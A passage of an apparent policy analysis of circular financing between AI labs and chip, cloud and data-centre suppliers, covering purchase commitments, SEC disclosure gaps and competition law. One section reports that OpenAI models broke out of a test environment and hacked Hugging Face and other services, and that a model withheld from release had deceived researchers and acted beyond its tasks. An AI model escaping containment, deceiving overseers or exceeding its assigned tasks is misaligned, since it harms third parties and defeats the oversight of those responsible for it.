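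A supplier's investment may weaken its bargaining position. Before investing, the supplier can refuse bad terms. Once it owns a large stake and has built data centres for one lab, it loses heavily if that lab fails or leaves. The lab cannot easily leave either, so both have reason to renegotiate.

### Do purchase commitments hurry releases?

A take-or-pay contract can make it more expensive for a lab to delay a model, because the lab must pay for the compute even if it doesn't use it. Suppose a new model would bring in $200 million a month and need $120 million of compute to serve its users. If the lab pays only for the compute it uses, each month of delay costs it $80 million. If it has already committed to paying for the compute and has no other use for it, each month of delay costs the full $200 million.

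In this example, the commitment makes waiting two and a half times as expensive but doesn't change how safe the model is. In practice, the lab could reduce this cost by using some of the idle chips for research or safety testing.

The labs' commitments are large enough for supplier control to matter. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October filing included $417 billion of future leases for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic would owe the same amount on those leases if it decided that a model needed six more months of testing.

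Labs would feel pressure to release models even if they owed their suppliers nothing. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a warning that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own AI research. If a lab hurries a release, that alone does not show that its commitments to suppliers were the cause, because the lab may have feared a competitor.

#### OpenAI's decisions in August and September 2026

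OpenAI has recently delayed work despite commitments of at least $688 billion. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning runs remained on hold (Fortune, 2026). The new safeguards caused "significant costs and delays" to OpenAI's research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

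OpenAI also withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. In internal tests the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

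These decisions are good evidence that large commitments do not force a lab to release every model or continue every training run. OpenAI accepted real costs while it was trying to raise money, when investor pressure should be strongest.

They are weaker evidence that commitments have no effect, because OpenAI probably gave up little. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, followed by two other models, so it still had new products to sell. During the August pause it kept working on customer products. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited only weeks longer for a better model.

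It is also impossible to know whether OpenAI would have waited longer, or tested more strictly, without its commitments. The public hears about models that a lab withholds but rarely learns which ones it released after an argument about whether they were ready. OpenAI also had other reasons for caution after the hacking incident, including its reputation and the risk of lawsuits.

The September decisions also do not test whether the foundation's safety committee can resist commercial pressure, because OpenAI's management was willing to withhold the model. The committee's power to halt a release would matter most if management wanted to go ahead.

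In September, OpenAI did not have to choose between withholding a model and paying its suppliers, but future decisions could be more expensive. Anthropic needs its sales to grow quickly to meet its payments up to 2030. If sales grew more slowly than it expects, withholding its best model for six months could leave it unable to pay its suppliers.

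## What do current filings reveal, and what disclosure is missing?

Anthropic had to list its commitments when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, so outsiders can judge how heavily supplier payments weigh on it. OpenAI has not had to publish such a list. Outsiders learn about its commitments mostly from the documents of its chipmaker, cloud providers and landlord, each of which reports only its own side.

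### The rules that already apply

US securities rules and accounting standards already make listed companies publish a good deal about circular financing.

| Requirement | What the company must report | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K | A major agreement outside its ordinary business, or a large new debt or guarantee, within four business days | Ordinary sales contracts, and letters of intent that bind nobody |
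| Note on guarantees | The most it could have to pay, how long the guarantee lasts, what would trigger payment and any right to recover the money | The likely payment, as opposed to the largest |
| Note on related parties | Material dealings with companies it controls or can significantly influence | Customers in which it owns a small stake |
| Note on major customers | Sales to each customer that provides at least 10% of revenue | The customer's name, and customers that buy through other companies |
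| Management's discussion | Known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on sales or profit | Amounts, because managers can describe a trend in words |
| Exhibits | The text of major contracts | Terms that the company considers immaterial and confidential |

Under the 8-K rule, Nvidia reported its guarantee for the Ohio deal on the day it announced the deal. Six days earlier, the Morgan Stanley analyst Joseph Moore had told clients that Nvidia's credit exposure was "mostly confined to credit backstops with a couple of smaller neoclouds", according to State of AI. That was a fair reading of what Nvidia had filed by then. The rule covers only agreements that bind the company, so Nvidia did not have to file an 8-K for its September 2025 letter of intent with OpenAI.

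The rule on major customers has limits. Until 2020 the SEC could also require a company to name such a customer if losing it would seriously harm the business. It then replaced that requirement with a general duty to discuss dependence on key customers. Cape Fear Advisors adds that the numerical tests for customers and transactions use a single year's figures or a single deal, while the labs' commitments run for about five to twenty years.

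In the management's discussion in its August quarterly report, Nvidia wrote that AI clouds and model makers lacked the financing they needed, and that this could slow its own revenue growth. It expected its new capacity backstops to let neoclouds deploy "incremental NVIDIA AI infrastructure". The natural reading is that Nvidia expects its support to produce sales it would not otherwise make, and the company is legally answerable for what it writes in the report. But it gave no figure, so readers cannot tell how much of its sales depends on that support.

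### Following one loop through the documents

The Ohio deal is a good test of these rules because the guarantor, Nvidia, and the landlord, SB Energy, have both filed documents with the SEC. Nvidia reports every quarter, and SB Energy has applied to sell shares to the public.

| Link in the loop | Where it appears | What an outsider can see | What Nvidia has not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rents the site from SB Energy | Nvidia's quarterly report | 20-year leases, nine phases, about 4.25 gigawatts | The rent |
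| Nvidia guarantees the site's value | 8-K, quarterly report and form of contract | The $105 billion cap and the triggers | The guaranteed value in each year |
| Nvidia buys shares in SB Energy | Press release | $1.5 billion | The price per share |
| Nvidia buys shares in OpenAI | Company announcements | $30 billion | How much it had paid by July |
| OpenAI rents compute from Nvidia's customers | Nvidia's quarterly report | One unnamed company bought a "meaningful amount" | The name and the amount |
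| Somebody buys the chips for Ohio | Nvidia's blog post | $150 billion to $200 billion for each generation | Who will buy them, and with whose money |

In its note on guarantees, Nvidia names the landlord, the tenant's parent and the guarantor, so a patient reader can piece together the central contract. The note omits Nvidia's agreement to invest in the landlord, which Nvidia (2026) announced in a press release. It also omits that the tenant was already a shareholder in the landlord. Rooprai and Bautzer report that OpenAI and SoftBank had put $1 billion into SB Energy some months earlier.

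The related-party rules probably do not fill this gap. Nvidia owns less than 4% of OpenAI, and $1.5 billion would buy about 3% of SB Energy, the landlord, at the $50 billion valuation it was seeking in September. Neither stake would normally count as significant influence, so Nvidia can guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations between the two companies without treating either as a related party.

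Cape Fear Advisors reports that SB Energy's registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, listed a backlog of about $439 billion. SB Energy's revenue in 2025 was $213.5 million. The company expected to record only about $1 billion of the backlog as revenue within 24 months, and it called the total "a hypothetical estimate based on management's assumptions". Nvidia's cap equals a little under a quarter of that backlog, but a reader cannot simply match the two numbers because SB Energy is also building for OpenAI in Texas.

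Nvidia's purchase of OpenAI shares is hard to trace even in its own accounts, which combine its shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and many other private companies in a single line. Net additions to its private shareholdings were $17.9 billion in the quarter to April and $13.1 billion in the quarter to July. Neither figure is large enough to include a single payment of $30 billion, so Nvidia probably paid in instalments, unless it recorded some of the money elsewhere. At the end of July it had also promised to invest another $25 billion in private companies, and readers can't tell whether any of that was for OpenAI.

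### The terms Nvidia left out

Nvidia filed the standard form of the Ohio contract on 26 August, the day of its results call. US rules let a company black out parts of a contract without asking first if it considers them both immaterial and confidential, but SEC staff can ask to see the full text.

Some of these deletions hide very little. Nvidia blacked out the names of the tenant and its parent, although it names OpenAI in the notes to the same report. More importantly, it removed the discount rate and the formula for its payment, and left out the schedule of guaranteed values.

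The discount rate presumably converts a new tenant's future rent into a value today. Suppose the guaranteed value is 100 when OpenAI defaults, and a new tenant agrees to pay 10 a year for 15 years. At a rate of 5%, that rent is worth about 104 today, so Nvidia pays nothing. At 8% it is worth about 86, so Nvidia pays about 14. At 10% it is worth about 76, so Nvidia pays about 24. If the guaranteed value were the full $105 billion, using 8% instead of 5% would cost Nvidia about $15 billion, even with the same tenant and rent.

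Nvidia's notes also don't specify which credit rating would end the guarantee, referring only to OpenAI "achieving a satisfactory credit rating". The lowest investment-grade rating is BBB-, and A- is three steps higher. If the contract requires A-, Nvidia could remain liable for years after most lenders had come to regard OpenAI as a safe borrower.

The contract also refers to a separate letter agreement containing promises Nvidia received in return for the guarantee. Nvidia did not list that letter among the report's exhibits. The report's notes confirm the main benefit, exclusivity at the site, but do not explain the exceptions to it. Nine days earlier, State of AI had complained that the exclusivity was unclear from the 8-K.

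### Customers without names

Nvidia's largest customer in the July quarter provided 16% of its revenue, or about $15.4 billion. Over the first half of its financial year, three customers together provided 44%. Nvidia did not name any of them. They are "direct customers", a group that includes server makers and distributors as well as cloud companies, so they may not be the companies that use the chips. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan provided $27.0 billion in the July quarter, or 28% of revenue. Many of them are presumably manufacturers that build servers for other companies.

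A lab can therefore be a large source of demand without appearing in the note on major customers. Suppose a lab's computing needs account for 20% of a chipmaker's sales, but the lab rents from four cloud companies that each make up 5% of those sales. No buyer reaches the 10% threshold, so the chipmaker does not have to report any of them.

Nvidia estimates that one "AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful part of its revenue by renting cloud services from Nvidia's customers. The company is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words, but Nvidia does not disclose the amount. It has given a figure for possible future sales. In its post about Ohio, Nvidia put the opportunity from OpenAI at roughly $600 billion of Nvidia products through 2030.

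Five direct customers owed Nvidia about $44 billion at the end of July, 70% of its unpaid customer bills. The largest debtor owed about $13.9 billion. No customer had bought more than $15.4 billion of products in the quarter, so the largest debtor had either paid for very little of its latest purchases or was still paying for older ones. Nvidia attributes the rise in unpaid bills to longer payment terms for certain customers with strong credit. Readers cannot tell whether any of these customers also receive Nvidia's investments or guarantees.

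The same report has similar gaps elsewhere. Nvidia received warrants in listed companies during the quarter, worth $824 million at the end of July, but did not name the companies. It also held $3.3 billion of stakes in "infrastructure financiers", which could be funding Nvidia's customers. It moved one unnamed company from its group for neoclouds and other businesses into its hyperscaler group because the company's business model had changed. Analysts use the split between those groups to estimate how much demand comes from buyers that don't need Nvidia's help.

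### When the lab is private

In the United States, a private company generally has to publish accounts only once it has more than 2,000 shareholders of record, or 500 who do not qualify as experienced or wealthy investors. Employees who received shares as pay do not count. A lab can raise tens of billions of dollars from a few large investors without coming close to either number.

Investors in listed suppliers therefore depend on press reports. On 8 October 2026, after the *Financial Times* reported OpenAI's sales, shares fell at seven companies that supply AI computing. Cape Fear Advisors found no mention of OpenAI in anything those companies filed that day or the next. None of them had broken a rule, because the news concerned a customer's sales and their own contracts had not changed.

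Filings by smaller companies can reveal part of a private lab's finances. Nscale's registration statement, filed in September, valued its agreements with Anthropic at up to $44.6 billion. The following month, Anthropic published commitments totaling $895 billion, of which Nscale accounted for about 5%. OpenAI has not yet filed, so it is harder to tell how large any one of its commitments is relative to the total.

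### What officials, senators and researchers have asked for

In May 2026 Sheri York, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, told a conference in New York that data-centre financing was raising many accounting questions for her office. One deal can involve the rules on both leases and reporting investments in other companies. York called for clear disclosure so that investors could understand how "that single transaction ties together" (Iacone, 2026, *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing*). An investor in the Ohio deal has to piece this together from a press release, an 8-K, a quarterly report and another company's registration statement. York's remarks create no new duty, but she invited companies to bring their questions to her office.

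The SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters on 30 October that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). He said the main concern was "accurate disclosures about material information" and that "enforcement will be present" where companies fell short. Reuters mentioned circular deals among investors' worries, but it did not identify any company or transaction under examination (EconoTimes, 2026, *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*).

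Woodcock's interest may be broader than financing, or different from it. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* describes his concern as partly about companies that do not properly disclose their use of AI. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee had a similar focus in December 2025, when it recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it and report its material effects on their business. These disclosures would not show an investor who paid for a customer's chips. Later reports that the SEC was investigating Nvidia's accounting identify a company but are no more specific about the subject.

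The SEC has also been bringing fewer cases. It took 348 enforcement actions in the year to September 2026, and the money it obtained fell to about $1.1 billion, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The law firm warns clients not to assume their risk has fallen, because the agency's leaders call the year a starting point and want staff to do more.

In January 2026 four Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren, wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about data-centre debt. They asked the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators that Bessent chairs, to open a formal investigation and compel data from financial institutions exposed to AI-related debt (Bisnow's *4 Democratic Senators Call On Treasury Secretary To Probe Data Center Debt*). Their main example was Meta's Louisiana campus, for which a separate company issued $27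 billion of bonds that stayed off Meta's balance sheet. Warren argued that this structure "conceals the company's true financial condition".

"Conceals" is a strong word for a deal that Meta described to its investors, including its guarantee. But a reader who looks only at Meta's debt will miss the deal, so the senators' request for data is sensible regardless of Meta's motives. The council's powers to demand information apply to financial companies, so it could ask lenders what they hold, but it probably could not demand information from a chipmaker or a lab.

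In *Investigate Circular Spending Deals Across the AI Supply Chain*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, urges federal policymakers to investigate these deals and identify where a sound investment strategy becomes fraudulent round-tripping. Accounting rules already partly define this boundary, because a sale without commercial substance does not count as revenue. An investigation could still find evidence that no filing would contain, such as emails showing whether a customer wanted the chips. Neither the institute nor the senators propose a disclosure format.

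### Four possible reforms

#### A table of supported customers

A supplier could publish a table of its sales to each customer that receives more than, say, $1 billion of its funding or guarantees. None of the officials, senators or researchers above has proposed this, so the table is only an illustration. The version below shows one row vertically, with two examples. The first is an invented customer of a chipmaker with $100 billion of quarterly sales, and the second uses what Nvidia has published about OpenAI.

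| Column | Invented customer | Nvidia and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales this quarter, including through other companies | $8 billion | Not published |
| Supplier's shares in the customer | $5 billion, all paid | $30 billion announced |
| Maximum guarantees | $20 billion, signed but not in effect | $105 billion, signed but not in effect |
| Expected payment on guarantees | $1.2 billion | Not published |
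| When the guarantees end | 2048, or at a BBB rating | 20 years after each lease begins, or at a "satisfactory" rating |
| Bills with more than 90 days to pay | $0.5 billion | Not published for each customer |
| Connected contracts | Lease with a landlord in which the supplier owns 3% | SB Energy leases; $1.5 billion investment in SB Energy |

The sum of the first column would be the most useful number in the table. Nvidia's own cash probably paid for 10% to 20% of its recent sales, but that estimate rests on assumptions about where the money went. The table would replace some of those assumptions with the company's own records. The total would still be an upper limit on the sales that depend on Nvidia's help, because the table would not show what customers would have bought without it.

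#### Linking connected contracts

York came closest to proposing this disclosure, although she did not suggest a method. A company could give each arrangement a reference number and use it wherever part of the arrangement appears in the notes, the list of investments or the exhibits. If SB Energy used the same number as Nvidia, readers could quickly follow the Ohio deal across both companies' filings.

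Accountants already link a sale and an investment when a supplier negotiates both with one customer at the same time. The harder cases involve a third company, as in Ohio. FASB's October proposal covers some payments to third parties, but only their effect on revenue.

#### Labels for maturity and status

Companies could state when each commitment falls due and how firm it is. Until 2020, the SEC required most listed companies to give the approximate timing in a table that divided their contractual obligations into payments due within one year, in one to three years, in three to five years and later. The SEC dropped the table because most of the information was already in the accounts. That was reasonable when the amounts were smaller, but the Federal Reserve has since counted $3 trillion of commitments at only seven companies.

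Five labels would probably be enough to show how firm each agreement is, such as "announced", "signed with conditions", "binding", "in effect" and "paid". Nvidia's memorandums with investment firms would be "announced", and the Ohio guarantee would be "signed with conditions".

Nscale's registration statement shows why figures should also be labelled with their dates. It reported $103.4 billion of customer contracts at the end of August, but $56.4 billion of contracted revenue under the accounting rules and $2.0 billion of lease payments at the end of June. Almost all of the difference comes from the Anthropic agreements, worth up to $44.6 billion, that Nscale signed on 25 August. Adding them to the June figures gives $103.0 billion.

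#### Confidential reports from large private labs

A private lab could report its commitments to a regulator without publishing them. Large private fund managers have filed confidential reports with the SEC for more than a decade, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council can use the data. No one quoted above has proposed a similar requirement for AI labs, which would probably need a new law.

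Each lab could list its suppliers, the payments it owes them by year, the shares they hold and the events that would let them end a contract. Regulators could combine these lists with the lenders' data that the senators want to see when two lenders were relying on the same lab's promise, or when several suppliers expected the same future revenue. Investors would not see the reports, but regulators could publish totals without naming anyone, as the Federal Reserve did in November.

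### Cost, secrecy and materiality

Cost is a weak objection to requiring more disclosure from the largest suppliers. Nvidia already estimates how much indirect customers buy, using purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data, and it publishes most of its commitments by year. The main new expense would be auditing the estimates, and a high threshold would exempt smaller companies. The cost would be harder to absorb for a neocloud with a few hundred staff, so it would make sense to start with the suppliers.

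Trade secrets are a better reason to limit disclosure. If Nvidia published its sales to OpenAI every quarter, AMD would know how much business it could try to win. Grouping customers would not help much, because competitors would still recognise the largest. Publishing the figures a year late would protect current negotiations but make them less useful to investors in a fast-moving market. The regulator could receive names and prices immediately, while the public saw only the total.

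The claim that the omitted terms are immaterial deserves more scepticism. The schedule and discount rate determine the more probable losses, so a shareholder estimating those losses would surely find these terms important. Nvidia can fairly argue that shareholders know the worst case from the $105 billion cap, but the worst case is unlikely.

In March 2026, SEC Chair Paul Atkins told the Financial Stability Oversight Council that "disclosure checklists" could not replace transparency based on materiality, according to Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026). Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important when making an investment decision.

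His argument is a good one, because companies respond to checklists with boilerplate and can design deals to avoid a fixed definition. If the table covered only direct support, a supplier could avoid reporting by funding an infrastructure financier that then lent to the customer. A general duty to report anything material is harder to avoid, and it led to the disclosure of the Ohio guarantee.

However, each company judges materiality for its own shareholders. A $1 billion guarantee is small for Nvidia, which earns that much in less than two days, but it may determine whether a neocloud can borrow. If several suppliers each make commitments they reasonably consider immaterial, no one has to report the combined amount. Lenders and bank supervisors also need information that a supplier's shareholders might not care about. This suggests leaving most public disclosure to Atkins's test and using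 confidential reports to measure the risk to the financial system. The table of supported customers is the exception because it concerns the quality of reported sales, which matters to shareholders.

The SEC has been moving towards less disclosure. In February, Jenkins (2026) reported on a blog for securities lawyers that Atkins wanted to trim disclosure rules. The head of the SEC's corporate finance division had asked for ideas to "reduce immaterial disclosure" and planned a formal rule on half-yearly reports. With half-yearly reports, readers might not have learned about the latest jump in Nvidia's supply commitments until early 2027, unless Nvidia voluntarily disclosed it sooner.

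The SEC could obtain some of the missing disclosure without a new rule. Its staff regularly write to companies with questions about their reports, and later publish the letters and replies. They could ask Nvidia to estimate its sales to customers it funds or guarantees, and Nvidia would have to give a figure or explain why it is not material.

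## What can competition law do about supplier stakes?

Competition authorities can demand a supplier's private documents, sue to block an investment and ask a court to make the supplier sell its shares. But an authority first has to show that its law covers the deal. Suppliers can provide much of their finance, such as warrants, non-voting shares and lease guarantees, without notifying anyone in advance.

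### How a small stake could harm competition

A chipmaker that owns part of one lab could deliver scarce chips to that lab before delivering them to its rivals. Suppose the chipmaker owns 4% of lab A, and early delivery makes A worth $10 billion more and its rival, lab B, worth $10 billion less. The chipmaker gains $400 million on its shares. If it also owns 3% of B, it loses $300 million there and gains only $100 million overall.

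B might respond by moving $1 billion of orders to another chipmaker. At Nvidia's 75% gross margin, the supplier would lose $750 million of profit, so favouring A would not pay. During a shortage, however, other buyers would take the chips B did not order. A supplier is therefore most tempted to favour its own investee when chips are scarce.

Nvidia owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it probably has little reason to favour one over the other. Labs and neoclouds in which it owns nothing have more reason to fear that it will favour their competitors. The Democratic US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Huang that US, EU and UK authorities had investigated Nvidia over practices that included giving chips first to companies in which it owns shares. They did not cite any finding that Nvidia had done so.

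A supplier could also use its money to keep rival chipmakers away from large customers. Designing a chip costs about the same however many the company sells. If the design costs $5 billion, a chipmaker that sells a million chips has to recover $5,000 on each, and one that sells 200,000 has to recover $25,000. A rival that could not compete for the largest labs might therefore never match Nvidia's prices. Nvidia's exclusivity at OpenAI's Ohio campus covers one site and is unlikely to have this effect alone, but many such contracts together could.

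The third risk is that a supplier learns its competitors' secrets. FTC staff found that cloud companies could see sensitive information about the labs they funded, and some of those companies also compete with the labs. A chipmaker with similar access might learn what a rival had offered the lab for its next order. It could then cut its own price just enough to win.

### When supplier finance brings in a competitor

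AMD's warrant to OpenAI probably increases competition. Nvidia controls about 90% of the market for high-end data-centre GPUs, according to Warren and Blumenthal, and a lab that moves to AMD has to adapt its software. The warrant compensates OpenAI for that work. Other customers could benefit too, because AMD can spread its design costs over more chips and customers can use AMD's offers when they negotiate with Nvidia.

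The same warrant from Nvidia would be more worrying, since it would reward customers for staying with the dominant supplier. In 2009 the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion, partly for giving rebates to computer makers that bought nearly all their processors from Intel rather than AMD. EU courts later cancelled that fine because the Commission had not properly shown that the rebates could shut out an equally efficient competitor. An authority challenging Nvidia's deals would need similar evidence that they could shut out such a competitor, and an investment announced alongside an order would not be enough.

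### What the Clayton Act forbids

Section 7 of the US Clayton Act bars a company from acquiring "any part" of another company's stock if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially, even if the stake carries no control or voting rights. The closest precedent is the case against the chemical company du Pont, which bought about 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919 and later supplied about two thirds of the carmaker's paints and finishes. In 1957 the Supreme Court held that the stake had helped du Pont win that business and violated Section 7. The government had sued in 1949, three decades after the purchase, so today's investments could also be challenged many years from now.

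Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, roughly 27%, is larger than du Pont's was in General Motors. But OpenAI's foundation elects its directors, and OpenAI has placed large orders with Microsoft's rivals, which makes it harder to argue that Microsoft's shares secured OpenAI's business. Nvidia's stake is much smaller, but its Ohio guarantee gives it another source of influence.

Section 7 exempts a company that buys shares solely for investment and does not use them to reduce competition. Du Pont could not rely on this exemption, and a supplier that obtained exclusivity in return for its investment would also have difficulty, because the exclusivity would be evidence of another purpose.

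Section 8 of the Clayton Act generally bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations. It could apply to a lab and a cloud company that sells its own AI models, but a chipmaker and a lab may not compete enough for it to apply. The section does not mention non-voting board observers, such as the one Microsoft once had at OpenAI.

### Which deals companies have to notify

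The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department of many large acquisitions and usually to wait 30 days before completing them. The basic threshold in 2026 is $133.9 million. The agencies can challenge a deal that did not require notification, but they may learn of it late, when it is harder to undo.

| Form of the deal | Notice before it closes in the US? | Example |
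|---|---|---|
| Voting shares | Generally yes, above the threshold | Nvidia's $5 billion purchase of Intel shares, cleared in December 2025 |
| Up to 10% of voting shares, solely for investment | No | Depends on the buyer's intentions |
| Non-voting shares | No | Amazon's and Google's Class N shares in Anthropic |
| Warrant | Not when the company receives it, but possibly when it takes up the shares | AMD's warrants to OpenAI and Meta |
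| Non-exclusive licence and hiring | No | Nvidia and Groq |
| Purchase contract or lease guarantee | Generally no | Nvidia's Ohio guarantee |

The 10% exemption is separate from the exception in Section 7. *The HSR rollercoaster*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, gives examples of conduct that would rule out the exemption, such as nominating a director or competing with the company, but selling to the company is not among them. Nvidia's stake in OpenAI is small enough to qualify, but Nvidia also publishes its own AI models, so OpenAI is arguably a competitor. Because filings are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether Nvidia notified regulators of its purchase.

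The FTC and the Justice Department are considering a narrower exemption. In the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), published in March, they proposed stating that the exemption does not cover an investor that uses its shares to influence a company's competitive decisions, including those that affect prices, quality or output. A lab's choice of chips affects all three, so the change could deny the exemption to a supplier that used its shares to win orders. According to A&O Shearman, one commenter warned that new rules could discourage ordinary shareholder involvement in how companies are run.

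#### The form itself

Companies now file on essentially the same form they used before February 2025. The FTC introduced a longer version that month, but a federal court in Texas struck it down on 12 February 2026, and on 19 March an appeals court refused to keep it in force during the appeal. The FTC still accepts the longer form from companies that choose to use it.

The change matters for supplier stakes because the longer form required companies to describe their supply relationships with each other and to give more information about shared directors. A chipmaker using the old form can report a share purchase without separately describing what it sells to the customer. Staff can ask for that information during the waiting period, but only if they know they need it.

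The Texas court objected that the FTC could not name one illegal merger in 46 years that the longer form would have stopped. It also noted that only about 8% of notified deals need further investigation, while every company would bear the cost of the form. A&O Shearman reports that the appeal is on hold and that the FTC must decide by January 2027 whether to continue it. The law firm also reports that the agency expects to propose new rules by the end of 2026, but it does not expect a final rule to take effect before 2028.

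### Nvidia's deal with Groq

Groq designs chips for inference, the running of trained AI models. On 24 December 2025 it announced that Nvidia had licensed its technology and would hire its founder, Jonathan Ross, along with its president and other staff. Press reports put the price at $20 billion, nearly three times the $6.9 billion at which investors had valued the whole company three months earlier. Groq kept its name, its cloud service and the right to license the same technology to others, including Nvidia's competitors.

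Nvidia did not have to notify regulators of the deal. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) explains that the FTC has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset under the HSR rules, whatever it costs, and that hiring people is not an acquisition.

Other large companies have used this structure, often called a reverse acquihire. Microsoft paid the AI start-up Inflection $620 million for a licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the staff it hired, according to American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*. In February 2026 Warren, Blumenthal and a third Democratic senator, Ron Wyden, urged the FTC and the Justice Department to investigate such deals and to block or reverse any that broke the law. *Warren, Wyden, Blumenthal Call on Federal Regulators to Investigate Meta, Google, NVIDIA* (Office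 of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) names Meta's deal with Scale AI, Google's with Windsurf and Nvidia's with Groq.

On 19 March, Warren and Blumenthal wrote to Huang to ask whether Nvidia had chosen the structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny, what share of Groq's workforce it would hire and whether other companies could still license the designs. They argued that Groq's technology would become less valuable to other licensees because the people who improved it now worked for Nvidia.

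The senators also cited a Reuters report that OpenAI had considered Groq's chips for some inference work and that the licensing deal ended the talks. On the day of Nvidia's investment in February, OpenAI announced its plan to use Nvidia's systems for inference. An authority that examined only the investment would miss the earlier loss of an alternative supplier. OpenAI still had other choices, however, and in January it signed a large contract with Cerebras, another maker of inference chips.

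#### Was the structure a way to avoid review?

Under Rule 801.90 of the HSR rules, authorities can disregard a structure that companies adopted to avoid notification and look at the substance of the deal. Companies have rarely faced penalties under it. In 2019 Canon and Toshiba each agreed to pay a $2.5 million penalty over a 2016 deal, in which Canon paid $6.1 billion for one non-voting share in Toshiba's medical business and options to buy the business's voting shares for a nominal price. Toshiba needed the money before its financial year ended, and Canon exercised the options only after clearance.

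The Canon case could matter for warrants. The authorities argued that Canon already owned the business in substance, because it had paid in full and would bear any gain or loss. A fully earned warrant to buy shares at one cent each would look similar. AMD's warrants are different so far, because OpenAI and Meta must first buy chips and meet other conditions.

HSF Kramer argues that the rule should not normally apply to deals like Groq's. In past cases a company paid early, used an agent or planned to move the shares later, and none of that happened in the Groq deal. But after the Canon case, FTC staff proposed a broader test based on whether the benefit that motivated the structure came from avoiding or delaying the filing. If Nvidia chose a licence mainly to close quickly without a review, the deal could fail that test.

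An authority would still have to show that the deal was in substance an acquisition. Its best evidence would be the price and the departure of the people who could make Groq a serious competitor. Nvidia's best evidence would be that Groq still operates and can license its technology. HSF Kramer accepts that a licence can be exclusive in practice, for example if the licensor dissolves after granting it.

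Enforcers have been suspicious of acquihires but have not adopted a fixed rule for them. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in January that no single test determines when such a deal becomes a notifiable acquisition (Mintz, *AI Acquihires Under Fire*, 2026). Koenig reported in March that the agency's top antitrust official thought these deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting (*FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, 2026).

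### Open investigations of Nvidia

The Justice Department has been investigating the Groq deal since shortly after its announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the department could seek fines but is unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal. Nvidia responded that Groq's story shows the American system working as designed. The Next Web also reports that Nvidia paid $6 billion to license technology from Poolside, an AI developer, and hired 109 of its staff, so investigators may look for a pattern of similar deals.

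A fine would probably not deter Nvidia. In a separate case, the investment firm KKR faces a proposed $250 million penalty for alleged HSR filing violations (Robinson, 2026, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*). That is a hundred times what Canon paid, but Nvidia earned that much in less than half a day during its July quarter.

The department is also reviewing Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, writes that officials are asking whether the deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI. Because Nvidia is buying the whole company, the authorities do not have to prove that an acquisition took place. Hess (2026), in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*, reported on 29 October that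 a broader, years-old antitrust investigation of Nvidia was continuing. The Groq and Hugging Face inquiries do not directly concern Nvidia's investments in its customers.

### Influence and control in Europe

The European Commission can review a deal under merger law only if it gives a company lasting control, which EU law defines as the possibility of exercising "decisive influence". A minority shareholder can have that influence if it can veto the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers. Under the Commission's guidance, a large long-term supply contract or a supplier's credit can also confer control in exceptional cases, when combined with shares or similar links. This could apply to a lab that gets most of its computing from one shareholder, but is much less likely to apply to labs with several suppliers.

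The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can act when a stake falls short of control but gives "material influence" over a company's commercial policy. A stake above 25% is usually enough, and a smaller one can be enough alongside board seats or important contracts. The target, or the two companies together, must also be large enough in the UK. Germany also reviews some stakes that fall short of control.

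| Authority and deal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Microsoft and OpenAI | November 2023: no review | OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany when Microsoft first gained influence |
| European Commission, Microsoft and OpenAI | June 2024: no merger review | Microsoft had not gained lasting control |
| CMA, Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024: no review | The companies did not meet the UK tests for turnover or share of supply |
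| CMA, Google and Anthropic | November 2024: no review | Google had not gained material influence |
| CMA, Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025: no review | Microsoft already had material influence, but it had not become de facto control |

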